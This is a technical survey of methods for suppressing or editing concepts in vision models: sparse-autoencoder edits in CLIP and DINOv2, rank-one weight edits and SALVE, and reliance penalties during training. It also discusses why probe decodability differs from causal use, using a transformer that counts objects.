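Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the edit step by step. They encode the activation, rebuild it, and record the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$. They then lower the chosen entry, decode the altered code, add $e$ back, and run the rest of the network. Everything except the chosen entry cancels out, so setting that entry to zero amounts to

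$$h' = h - u_j v_j.$$

In an invented example with two channels, the activation is $h = (2, 3)$. The code contains 2 units of "water", with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and 1.5 units of "bird", with direction $(0, 1)$. The rebuilt activation is $(1.6, 2.7)$ and the error is $(0.4, 0.3)$. Zeroing "water" and adding back the error gives $(0.4, 1.8)$. Projecting out the water direction would instead give $(-0.72, 0.96)$, which also removes part of "bird".

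The edit also differs from projection in how it treats clean images. If the water entry is zero, the edit subtracts nothing and the activation stays the same. Bareeva and colleagues needed a separate condition to leave images without the artefact unchanged, but here the encoder provides that condition, as long as it detects the concept reliably.

As with factorised concepts, imperfect reconstruction changes the output even before any concept is suppressed. Joseph and colleagues measured this change for autoencoders trained on the outputs of CLIP's MLPs. At layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 11), one autoencoder explained 82% of the variance, but using its reconstruction raised the model's loss from 3.41 to 4.52. At layer 5, another explained only 77%, but the loss rose to just 3.47. Reconstruction error can therefore do far more harm at one layer than at another. *Beyond Interpretability*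 (2025), which steers CLIP by raising the autoencoder's active entries, reports that steering can lower accuracy when the autoencoder reconstructs the images poorly. Its method switches steering off in such cases.

Adding back the error solves this problem, since an unedited code then returns exactly $h$. But the error may contain some of the concept. In the example, $(0.4, 0.3)$ is half a unit of the water direction, so a fifth of the water remains after the edit. The penalty makes such underestimates likely because it favors smaller entries. Joseph and colleagues don't say whether they added the error back, but zeroing random entries left their accuracy exactly unchanged at most layers, which would be surprising if they hadn't.

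These edits all leave the weights unchanged. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) instead uses an autoencoder to guide a permanent change to the weights.

### Blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues used this edit to test whether an entry represents the concept it is named after. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 entries on layer 11 of a CLIP model, and a linear classifier that tells 200 bird species apart with 79.9% accuracy. When a person selects patches of a photograph, the method lists the entries most active there, with example images for each.

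For a photograph of a blue jay, they selected patches on the wing and found an entry for blue feathers. Lowering it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Three other edits gave equally sensible results:

| Photograph | Suppressed entry | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Canada warbler | Black "necklace" on the chest | Wilson's warbler, which lacks it |
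| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

These are individual demonstrations, and Stevens and colleagues give no count of how often such an edit fails.

They also used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text, with a linear classifier that labels every patch. In a beach scene, they selected the sandy patches to find a "sand" entry, then suppressed it in every patch of the image, not just the selected ones. The classifier relabeled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels hardly changed.

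Stevens and colleagues take the stability of the other labels as evidence that the concepts are independent in practice, but part of that stability follows from the edit itself. The edit doesn't directly change patches where the sand entry is zero, and only the final transformer block can carry an effect to them from other patches. The same kind of edit was less selective when the entry covered several similar things, as when suppressing a "car" entry also removed a van.

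### Which entries can steer the output

The bird classifier had a trained final layer, but CLIP can also classify without one. It turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a tabby cat", encodes the phrase as a vector, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Joseph and colleagues used this to measure an entry's influence over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They set the entry to a fixed value in all patches and compared the word probabilities before ($P_i$) and after ($\tilde P_i$), over a set of images $I$:

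$$S_j = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2.$$

If the edit splits all the probability equally among $n$ words, this "steerability" is roughly $1/n$. An entry that always produces "dragon" scores close to 1, and one that spreads the probability over ten words scores about 0.1. They count an entry as steerable if it scores above 0.1 when set to 150. Larger values had no further effect.

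In the deeper layers, 10–15% of entries were typically steerable. Of the 12,000 entries tested at layer 11, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 of those could move all the probability to a single concept. The share was similar for CLIP's original neurons, but there are only 768 of those per layer. In a sample of a quarter of each, the roughly 12,000 entries could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, while the 192 neurons could reach about 50. The entries reached more words because there were far more of them.

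A high share in the deeper layers is not surprising, because a late entry acts almost directly on the comparison with words and more often stands for something that has a word. An early entry for an edge or a colour could affect many classes and still score low because no single word gains much. The measure is also based on raising an entry far above its usual value, so it doesn't show the effect of suppressing it.

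### Hair colour and backgrounds at every layer

Joseph and colleagues suppressed features to try to stop CLIP from relying on spurious concepts. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, CLIP had to tell men from women without using blond hair as a cue. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds cut out and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it had to tell water birds from land birds without using the background.

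One layer at a time, they zeroed the entries whose average activation was at least $\tau$ higher on images with the spurious concept than on images without it. They chose $\tau$ on validation images under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritised worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%.

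Under the strict rule, the gains were small. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11% at layers 7 and 8. The reported values move in steps of 0.56 points, which fits a group of 180 portraits, so the edit corrected about six of them. At layer 11, it corrected only one fewer. On Waterbirds, the best result was at layer 2, where worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61%. The paper's summary lists this result with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but that figure comes from a different autoencoder. The autoencoder that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, compared with 68.81% without an edit.

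The relaxed rule gave larger gains. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the autoencoders trained with a penalty.

| Layer | CelebA (77.78% unedited) | Waterbirds (22.43% unedited) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.89% | 22.43% |
| 1 | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| 2 | 82.78% | 24.61% |
| 3 | 83.33% | 33.96% |
| 4 | 79.44% | 27.73% |
| 5 | 80.56% | **36.60%** |
| 6 | 81.11% | 33.18% |
| 7 | 80.56% | 28.66% |
| 8 | 82.78% | 24.92% |
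| 9 | **86.67%** | 22.74% |
| 10 | 80.00% | 22.27% |
| 11 | 83.33% | 23.83% |

Overall accuracy also rose in the two best cases, from 92.78% to 94.72% on CelebA and to 70.07% on Waterbirds. CLIP still got nearly two thirds of the worst Waterbirds group wrong. Suppression at layer 11 gained only 1.4 points on Waterbirds despite the layer's many steerable entries, so the layer where entries most directly control the output can be a poor place to suppress a concept.

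Zeroing CLIP's original neurons, chosen in the same way, never changed either accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy to at most 80.56%. These results are fair evidence that the autoencoder separates the concepts more finely than the neurons do.

Zeroing random entries also made almost no difference, but this is a weak control. A Top-K autoencoder with $K = 64$ sets more than 99.8% of the entries to zero for any given token, so most of the randomly chosen entries were already zero.

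The one exception was at layer 2, where zeroing random entries of a Top-K autoencoder lowered overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.81% to 64.20%. The targeted edit at that layer with the same autoencoder raised accuracy from 68.81% to 71.95%, the figure in the paper's summary. This gain of 3.1 points was smaller than the 4.6-point loss from the random edit.

### Why the best layer might differ

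Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse concepts such as backgrounds are easier to remove in earlier layers, before they become entangled with others, and that local concepts such as blond hair may be easier to separate later. Under the relaxed rule, the best layer varied with the autoencoder but was always later for hair than for backgrounds. For hair in CelebA, it was 7, 8 or 9 with all five kinds of autoencoder they tried, though one has no result for layer 9. For backgrounds in Waterbirds, it was 1, 5 and 6 with the three kinds they tried.

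Each layer has its own autoencoder, so a layer may do well only because its autoencoder is good. The Top-K autoencoders with $K = 64$ allow a rough check. They explained 83% of the variance at layers 1 and 9, but only 68–70% at layers 2, 3 and 5. On Waterbirds, these autoencoders worked best at layer 1 (30.84%), gave no gain at layers 2 and 3, and recovered to 27.26% at layer 4, where they explained 80% of the variance. Differences in autoencoder quality may well have shifted the peak to layer 1, although layer 5 still gained three points with a poor autoencoder.

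Autoencoder quality does not explain why backgrounds were hard to suppress in late layers. At layers 7 to 10, the same kind of autoencoder explained 79–83% of the variance, but worst-group accuracy stayed at 22.43%. Quality does not explain the peak for hair either. Layers 1 and 9 had equally good autoencoders and both reached 79.44%, while layer 7 reached 84.44% with a slightly worse one. Joseph and colleagues report no comparable quality figures for the autoencoders in the table above. Kim and colleagues avoided part of this problem when comparing layers by choosing, for each layer, an autoencoder that explained more than 85% of the variance.

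Another possible cause is that the edits removed very different amounts at different layers, since the threshold $\tau$ was free to vary and activations may be larger at some layers than at others. The class token may matter too. Its code became much richer around layers 6 and 7, just before the best layers for hair. If information about hair reaches the class token at about that point, an edit there could remove it from both the patches and the class token, but nobody has tested this.

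Two concepts are also too few to test an explanation based on how diffuse a concept is. Hair colour and backgrounds differ in many other ways, and the images and classification tasks were different too. A better test would suppress several diffuse and several local concepts in the same photographs, with edits of equal size at every layer. For now, the data support the order found in this model, with backgrounds earlier than hair, more than they support this explanation for it.

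### Written words that mislead the model

CLIP was trained on pictures with captions, and it can classify a picture by a word written in it instead of by its subject. Writing "tiger" across a photograph of something else may be enough to make CLIP classify it as a tiger. This is called a typographic attack, and it is a convenient test of suppression because the experimenter can add the unwanted concept to any image.

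Joseph and colleagues compared the code for photographs with and without added words and selected the entries that were much more active when the words were present. They then added every entry whose writing direction was similar to that of an entry already selected, for a total of 495 of the 49,152 entries. Zeroing these entries gave the following accuracies on three collections of attacked images, shown alongside those of Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before each class name.

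| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed entries | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppression recovered much of the lost accuracy, especially on the third set, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 points. On its own, it beat Defense-Prefix by one point on one set and did worse on the other two. Combining the two methods makes sense because Defense-Prefix changes the text side of CLIP and suppression changes the image side.

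All of these edits were at the last layer, where they can work only by removing traces of the written word from the class token. Joseph and colleagues did not try earlier layers, where the edits might work better or worse.

### One concept in several entries

A second objection to sparse autoencoders is that a wide code may split a concept into finer ones, each with its own entry. For example, an autoencoder for a language model may have entries for "algebra" and "geometry" instead of one for "maths". Suppressing written words illustrates the problem, since it took 495 entries. Zeroing only one entry may leave much of the concept in place, which is also the drawback of zeroing one channel.

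*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last feature stage of a convolutional network that recognises aircraft types. Suppressing selected autoencoder entries had only small effects and never changed the final prediction. Blurring the image regions where those entries were active reduced the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur included neighbouring patches.

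The study concludes that the evidence is spread over several entries and positions. This is plausible, but blurring a region also removes concepts unrelated to the selected entry, so it should have a larger effect than suppressing that entry even if no concept is split.

Selecting entries by a threshold, as Joseph and colleagues did, partly answers the objection because it can catch many fragments of a concept at once. Searching for similar writing directions can catch more. Both methods risk including entries that serve other purposes. With written words, performance on ordinary pictures dropped only slightly. On Waterbirds, however, the strict rule often yielded no set of entries that helped, and the larger gains came only when the rule allowed some loss in the other groups.

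## Making a suppression permanent by changing the weights

Most of the edits so far leave the network's weights unchanged. Suppressing an autoencoder entry, for example, is an extra step that has to run for each image it edits. The alternative is to change a layer's weights so that the network suppresses the concept in every image without an extra step.

Changing the weights is sometimes equivalent to suppressing the activation, as when building a projection into the next linear step. If that step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, replacing $W$ with $W - W v\,v^\top$ has the same effect as projecting the unit direction $v$ out of the activation for every image. The subtracted matrix has rank one, so the edit changes the layer's response to only one direction in its input.

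However, the new weights apply to every image and, in a convolutional layer, to every position. A permanent edit therefore can't be limited to images where a detector finds a band-aid, as conditional suppression is, or to the patch under the band-aid. It leaves an image unaffected only if the activations entering the layer differ from those the concept produces.

### Treating snow as road

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which were rare in its training data. Their method treats a layer as a memory, in which the input vector at each position is a key and the output vector is the value stored under that key. David Bau and others had developed the idea for image-generating networks, where changing the value for the key "dome" could replace domes with trees.

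One example is enough for the edit. Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph $x$ of a police van, marked the road by hand, and pasted a snow texture over it to make a second picture $x'$. The keys $k^*_{ij}$ are the activations that enter the layer at the snowy positions of $x'$. The values $v^*_{ij}$ are the layer's outputs at the same positions of $x$, where the road is bare. The edit is thus a lasting form of matched-state replacement, since it trains the layer to output for snow what it outputs on a copy of the picture without snow. The new weights $W'$ come from

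$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \big\lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W') \big\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

Here $S$ is the set of snowy positions and $f$ is the layer. The vector $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, and $C$ is the sum of $k k^\top$ over the keys of many other images. The only unknown is the column $\Lambda$, so the update has rank one.

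The factor $C^{-1}$ protects other concepts. In a purely linear layer with a single key $k^*$, the best $\Lambda$ makes $W'k^*$ exactly $v^*$, and any other key $k$ receives a fraction $r(k)$ of the same change:

$$W'k = Wk + r(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad r(k) = \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

Suppose the keys have two channels, "bright" and "grainy". Brightness is more common than graininess in other images, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key for snow is $(2, 2)$ and the key for a cloud is $(2, 0)$. The cloud receives a fifth of the change, whereas it would receive half without $C^{-1}$. A ski slope whose key is also $(2, 2)$ receives the full change, whatever $\Lambda$ is.

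Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on photographs they collected of seven kinds of object on snowy roads, including racing cars, school buses and traffic lights, with about 20 photographs of most kinds. They edited a VGG-16 at its last convolutional layer, where Bau and colleagues switched off units. Errors fell in several classes, although the doctored picture used for the edit showed only a police van. Fine-tuning, or ordinary further training, on the same picture and its label did not help.

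The paper also reports accuracy on 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, which fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. This small drop is reassuring, but it is an average over all classes whose images contain snow. It may hide a larger loss in the classes most at risk, such as "ski", where snow is legitimate evidence. The paper warns against the edit when snow is essential to some class.

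### One class as the example, other classes as the test

A larger experiment used software to find concepts in existing test images and repaint them, for example giving vehicles wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues took images that the classifier got right before the repainting and counted its mistakes afterwards, before the edit ($N_{\text{pre}}$) and after it ($N_{\text{post}}$). The share of errors corrected is

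$$\frac{N_{\text{pre}} - N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}},$$

which is negative when the edit causes more mistakes than it fixes. The examples for each edit came from a single target class.

On new images of the target class, both editing and fine-tuning corrected many errors. In the other classes, editing with three examples often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed. In one case, the examples were English springer spaniels with snow in place of grass. Editing corrected the answer for 33% of the test images and introduced errors in 7%, while fine-tuning corrected 3% and introduced errors in 11%.

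Fine-tuning probably fails because it trains on a class label. If every training picture with snow shows a springer, the network can reduce its error by treating snow as evidence for springers. The edit uses no class label, so it doesn't teach the network this association. For example, in a typographic attack on CLIP, a paper label reading "iPod" made the model misclassify household objects. Fine-tuning the later layers on a labelled teapot corrected most of these errors, but the model then associated the word with "teapot" and recognised fewer real iPods. Rewriting the last layer so that it produced the same value for the word as for a blank area corrected all the errors without much loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. That test covered six objects and a single word, so it was easier than the attacks with many different words that Joseph and colleagues tried to suppress.

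Removing the rank-one restriction made the edits much less effective, apparently because the layer then overfitted to the few examples. The edits were more effective when the method required the right outputs over the whole picture rather than only at the repainted positions. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this requirement keeps the rest of the layer's behaviour from changing.

The collateral damage is low partly because the large experiment was limited to settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25%. If no setting qualified, no edit was made.

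### Later layers worked better

The candidate layers in the main experiments were layers 8, 10, 11 and 12 of the VGG networks, counting the thirteen convolutional layers from zero. Earlier layers had done worse in first trials. In a comparison on the ImageNet VGG-16, with ten examples and repainting as snow or graffiti, editing deeper layers corrected more errors, both in the target class and in the others. Fine-tuning a single layer worked best on the target class at the second-to-last layer, but its results on other classes seemed to get worse with depth.

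This is probably because the weights have to detect snow from the key alone. In an early layer, a key covers only a few pixels, which may not distinguish snow from other white things. Any change strong enough to affect snow would then affect many other things and lose more accuracy than the limit allows. Achtibat and colleagues could replace a band-aid at the first layer because a mask marked where it was, but a permanent edit has no mask for new images.

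Skip connections also limit the choice of layer in ResNets. They copy a block's input past the block's layers and add it to those layers' output, so the copy would dilute or cancel a change made inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer of a block and counted the copy as part of that layer's output.

### Scaling down a feature in the final layer

The snow edit starts from a pair of pictures. Flovik's method, SALVE, starts from a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. If $D$ is the autoencoder's decoder, the column for feature $l$ gives that feature's writing direction, and its entry $c_j = D_{jl}$ is the share of channel $j$. To suppress the feature, SALVE multiplies the weights of the final layer:

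$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|),$$

where $w_{ij}$ connects channel $j$ to class $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature instead.

The factor is the same for every class, so the rule has the same effect on the logits as scaling down each channel's activation by that factor. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder edit, SALVE weakens the feature's channels in every image, including images where other concepts activated them.

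Flovik tested this on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The autoencoder's input was the averaged channels after the last convolutional layer for the ResNet, and the class token after the last block for the transformer. In both networks, most classes had one dominant feature. Suppressing the "church" feature lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. On a picture of a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the ResNet's prediction from "church" to "golf ball".

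This result is weaker evidence of concept suppression than it looks. A feature just before the logits that is active for one class and little else is nearly the same as the class itself. Lowering the constant in the church logit would also stop the network from predicting "church" and leave the other classes intact. Flovik tried something similar by adapting ROME, a rank-one method for editing facts in language models, to push the church logit down to −10 for one photograph, with much the same effect as SALVE. Changing the activations along the same feature while the network ran also gave a similar result, so making the edit permanent did not noticeably change how selective it was.

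Suppressing a feature shared between classes is a more informative test. One such feature responded to tower shapes, both in churches and in old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, presumably because the model can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, and it fell when Flovik strengthened the feature, so the model seems to have treated towers as evidence against chain saws.

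The autoencoder separated the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 less cleanly. Suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish still lowered accuracy on that class. Moderate edits did limited damage to other classes, and stronger edits did more. Editing activations along the same feature produced nearly the same pattern, so the quality of the feature seems to matter more than whether the edit changes activations or weights.

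### The critical strength

SALVE also offers a measure of how much a prediction depends on a feature. Flovik defines the critical strength $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ as the value of $\alpha$ at which the class's logit, without its constant term, reaches zero. As long as no channel has been scaled all the way to zero, the answer is

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\, w_{ij} x_j},$$

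with $x_j$ the activation of channel $j$.

Zero is not the point where the prediction changes. Take the invented ski-resort classifier again, with snow at 1.5, mountain at 1.0 and house at 0.4, and suppose the snow feature has the decoder entries 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The logits start at 3.8 for "ski resort" and 3.1 for "mountain peak", and fall to

$$3.8 - 2.7\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3.1 - 1.8\alpha.$$

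They cross at $\alpha = 0.78$, where the prediction changes. The formula gives a critical strength of 1.41, but the snow channel reaches zero at 1.25 and can't fall further. Beyond that point, only the mountain channel keeps shrinking, and the "ski resort" logit reaches zero at 2.67.

Flovik compared $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ with the strength at which accuracy on a class fell to 50%. In the ResNet-18, the two were close. In the transformer, accuracy fell to half well before the logit reached zero, and the formula was a poor estimate because many channels had already hit their limit. The 50% point or the margin over the runner-up is therefore a better guide than $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ to when answers change.

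Ten autoencoders trained from different starting points gave nearly identical curves of accuracy against suppression strength, but the batch size used to fine-tune the ResNet made a large difference. When Flovik used batches of 8 to 16 images, moderate strengths suppressed every class almost completely. With batches of 64 to 128, some classes kept part of their accuracy even under strong suppression.

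### Training a network not to depend on the background

Both of these methods edit a finished network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, put the suppression into training. They add a penalty to the ordinary training error $\mathcal{R}$ for letting a concept influence the output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(h, v)^2\big].$$

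$\nu$ measures how much the class score $s$ depends on the concept direction $v$ at the chosen layer. The simplest version is the gradient of $s$ along $v$, $\nabla_h s \cdot v$, the sensitivity Been Kim and colleagues used to test trained networks. "Gradient × Input" multiplies this gradient by the amount of the concept in the image, $v^\top h$. "Shuffle" replaces the amount of the concept in the image with the amount from another image and measures how much the score changes.

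If the rest of the network is a linear layer with weights $w$, these measures are all zero exactly when $w^\top v = 0$. Projecting out $v$ would then not change the score, because the score doesn't depend on the component of the activations along $v$. The activations may still encode the concept, so meeting this condition is not the same as erasing it.

Fel and colleagues tested the penalties on DINOv2 with their own version of Waterbirds. All 2,066 training pictures showed land birds on land or water birds on water, so a classifier could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each pasted on both backgrounds, as the difference between the average activations on water and on land. Unlike the training pictures, these pairs change the background while keeping the bird the same, and they need no bird labels.

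Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The table compares this with the results of training with the penalties when all the network's weights could change. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| | Last layer | Block 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy with the penalties | 93–97.7% | 85.9–93.8% |
| Background AUROC along the original direction | near 1.0 for some penalties, towards chance for the most accurate | 0.98–1.0 for all |
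| Same, with projection, LEACE or INLP in place of a penalty | towards chance | at chance |
| New nonlinear probe after those three | also fails | still detects the background |

The penalties gave higher accuracy at the last layer, but block 9 was the only layer where all of them left the background readable. At block 9, Shuffle did best and Gradient × Input did worst. Accuracy may be lower at block 9 because attention runs again after it. If the penalty there covers only the class token, later blocks can still get background information from the patch tokens. Fel and colleagues did not isolate this cause.

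These accuracies are far above the 36.6% that Joseph and colleagues reached on Waterbirds by suppressing entries in CLIP, but the comparison is unfair because they trained no classifier for the task and used a different network and different pictures.

### How training gets around a penalty

The background becomes unreadable at the last layer because of the form of the penalty. Gradient × Input is a product, so training can lower it either by making the score less sensitive to the background or by removing the background from the activations. The plain gradient penalty kept the two backgrounds separate in activation space, whereas the Gradient × Input penalty merged them. When Fel and colleagues stopped the penalty from acting on $v^\top h$ directly, the background stayed readable.

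Training can also change which direction represents a concept. When the penalty applied to a fixed direction, the network learned to represent the background along a different one, where the penalty had no effect. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction from the paired pictures every 100 steps in most runs. In a test with Gradient × Input at the last layer, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%. With 5,000 steps between updates, the network's dependence on the background returned after each update. These problems did not occur when the rest of DINOv2 was frozen and only the classifier on top was trained. Worst-group accuracy then exceeded 94% with every penalty, and the original direction detected the background as well as before.

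The erasing methods failed in another way at block 9. After training with LEACE in place there, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. These results show the weakness of LEACE in earlier layers in a real network. The averages for the two backgrounds matched, but the activations still spread in different directions around them. However, the network trained with the erasure in place, so it could learn to work around it. A network that had finished training before the erasure might recover less of the background information.

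When the activations were fixed, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Under matched settings, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference between averages and about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe. The probe gives a direction for reading the concept from the activations, whereas the difference between averages approximates the direction in which the concept is written into them.

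Fel and colleagues also tried the penalties on a medical shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. When every collapsed lung in the training X-rays had a drain and no healthy one did, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, against 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalising the drain direction closed most of that gap. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points in a single run.

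### Undoing the edit and finding its side effects

Removing the extra step undoes an activation edit. The snow edit is nearly as easy to reverse, because it adds a known matrix to one layer's weights, and subtracting that matrix restores them. SALVE multiplies the weights, so dividing by the same factors restores them, except for any weight multiplied by zero. Reliance training can change every weight in the network, so reversing it requires a saved copy of the old weights.

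The side effects are harder to compare because each study measured them differently. Santurkar and colleagues measured overall accuracy and accuracy on other snowy pictures, while Flovik measured every class separately, which revealed the effect on chain saws. For DINOv2, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds covers only the distinction between two kinds of bird. It doesn't measure how the training affected the other things DINOv2 represents, which would matter to anyone who wanted to use the network for another task.

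Later layers gave better predictions in both studies that compared depths, although Waterbirds accuracy was not much lower at block 9. SALVE changes only the final layer, and Flovik leaves earlier layers to future work. An edit to the final layer changes how much a concept counts towards each class but not how the network forms the concept. In the snow edit, the concept is already present in the keys, and the new weights change only what the layer outputs in response. In reliance training at block 9, the penalty can alter the blocks below it as well as those above.

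## Layers where a concept can be read but not used to change the answer

When Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 with reliance penalties at block 9, probes could still detect the background almost perfectly, although the classifier no longer depended on it much. A concept can be readable at a layer without the rest of the network using it, so testing for use requires editing the concept's activations. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across fields, makes the same distinction with an example from neuroscience. Researchers credit one area of the monkey brain with representing the direction of motion partly because interfering with that area changes the monkey's decisions.

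Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested how well they could read the count at each layer of a vision transformer that counts objects, and whether replacing activations there changed the answer. Replacing activations often left the answer unchanged at the layers where they could read the count best.

### Counting black squares

The images contain one to ten black shapes, each either a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three patches in a row. Every patch is completely black or completely empty, so it is clear which tokens belong to which object. Huang and Chang generated 100 images for each count and used three quarters of them to fine-tune a twelve-block transformer, which then counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image.

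Linear probes were trained at each layer to predict the count from a single token. One probe used a token from an object, another used the class token, and a third used a token from the empty background. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

To test use, they applied activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one run of the network into another. If $h_{s,i}^{\ell}$ is token $i$ at layer $\ell$ for a source image and $h_{t,i}^{\ell}$ is the same token for a target image, the edit is

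$$h_{t,i}^{\ell} \leftarrow h_{s,i}^{\ell},$$

and the later layers then run as usual. If the answer moves towards the source image's answer, the later layers use something in that token.

In the main example, one image contains a square A and a rectangle B, and the other is the same image without B. The network answers "2" for the first and "1" for the second. Huang and Chang copied tokens in both directions between the images and recorded the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1". Copying the empty patches over B is a matched-state replacement, the same kind of swap that *Inference Dynamics* makes in photographs.

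| | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the count from an object token | Poor | Improving, but imprecise | Above 90% |
| Reading the count from the class token | Poor | Above 90% | High |
| Copying B, or the empty patches in its place | Changes the answer | No change | No change |
| Copying A, which is in both images | No change | Changes the answer | No change |
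| Copying the class token | No change | No change | Changes the answer |

The least expected result is that copying A's token in the middle layers changed the answer, even though A is the same square in the same place in both images. The copy from the two-object image changed the one-object image's answer from "1" to "2", and the reverse copy changed "2" to "1". By those layers, attention had evidently brought information about B into A's token.

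Images with more objects show the middle layers in more detail. In one pair, the source image showed a rectangle and three squares, and the target image showed only the rectangle. The table lists the network's answer for the target image after copying. Layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Copied from the four-object image | Layers 6–7 | Layer 8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rectangle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
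| The rectangle and one square | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Copying the rectangle and two squares never produced "4" either. In another pair, the source image had a rectangle and two squares, and the target image had only the squares. Copying both squares raised the answer from 2 to 3 at layers 6 to 9. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

They take the incomplete recovery as further evidence that object tokens in the middle layers hold only an imprecise count. But the copied tokens might hold the right count while the target image's remaining tokens shift the answer back towards 1. An answer in between would then reflect information from both images.

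### Why a late token can have no effect

Since the logits depend only on the class token, patch tokens affect the answer only through attention. Leaving out normalisation, one attention step changes the class token to

$$z_{\text{cls}}' = z_{\text{cls}} + \sum_j a_j\, W z_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $W$ is a matrix that determines what gets copied. Suppose a token has two channels, "object here" and "count", and holds $(1, 2)$. If $W$ passes on only the first channel, changing the token to $(1, 1)$ has no effect on the class token as long as the attention weights stay the same. A probe can still read the second channel perfectly. The count also has no effect if $a_j$ is close to zero.

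No attention follows layer 11, so the result there was certain in advance. The results at layers 9 and 10 are more informative, because attention could still have used the object tokens.

Redundancy may also explain some of the late-layer results. In the last layers, background tokens hold the count as well. If the image has 49 patches, the usual number for this model, copying one token leaves 48 others with the old count. Attention might still use all of them together, even if changing any single one makes no difference. Replacing every patch token at once would show whether it does, but Huang and Chang copied only the tokens of chosen objects.

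The class token in the middle layers needs another explanation, because the network does eventually use that token. Suppose that in a one-object image, the class token contributes −1 to the margin of "2" over "1" by the middle of the network, and later blocks add −4 from the patch tokens, for a final margin of −5. In a two-object image, the contributions are +1 and +4. A probe can read the right answer for both images from the sign of the middle-layer contribution. But copying the middle-layer class token from the two-object image into the one-object image gives $1 - 4 = -3$, so the answer stays "1". Copying it after the later blocks gives +5 and changes the answer to "2". Huang and Chang suggest much the same mechanism, in which attention keeps writing to the class token after the count has become readable there, though they call their account preliminary.

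### Why an earlier token can have an effect that a probe misses

In the earliest layers, an object's token mostly indicates that its patch is black. This is the same whether the image has two objects or ten, so the token gives a probe almost no information about the count. Later layers compute the count by combining many such tokens, so removing one object's tokens lowers it by one. The edit therefore changes the count even in layers where a probe for the count fails, though a probe for black patches would have succeeded there.

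In the middle layers, a token may hold the count mixed with something else. For example, A's token might hold $r + n$, where $n$ is the count and $r$ depends on the square's position, while another token holds $r$ alone. A later layer can subtract $r$ to get $n$. A probe given only A's token can't separate the two numbers and will do poorly if $r$ varies a lot between images. Activation patching still works because A is in the same place in both images, so $r$ is the same. If $r$ is 6, the token holds 8 in the two-object image and 7 in the one-object image. Copying the 8 into the one-object run gives $8 - 6 = 2$, and the answer changes.

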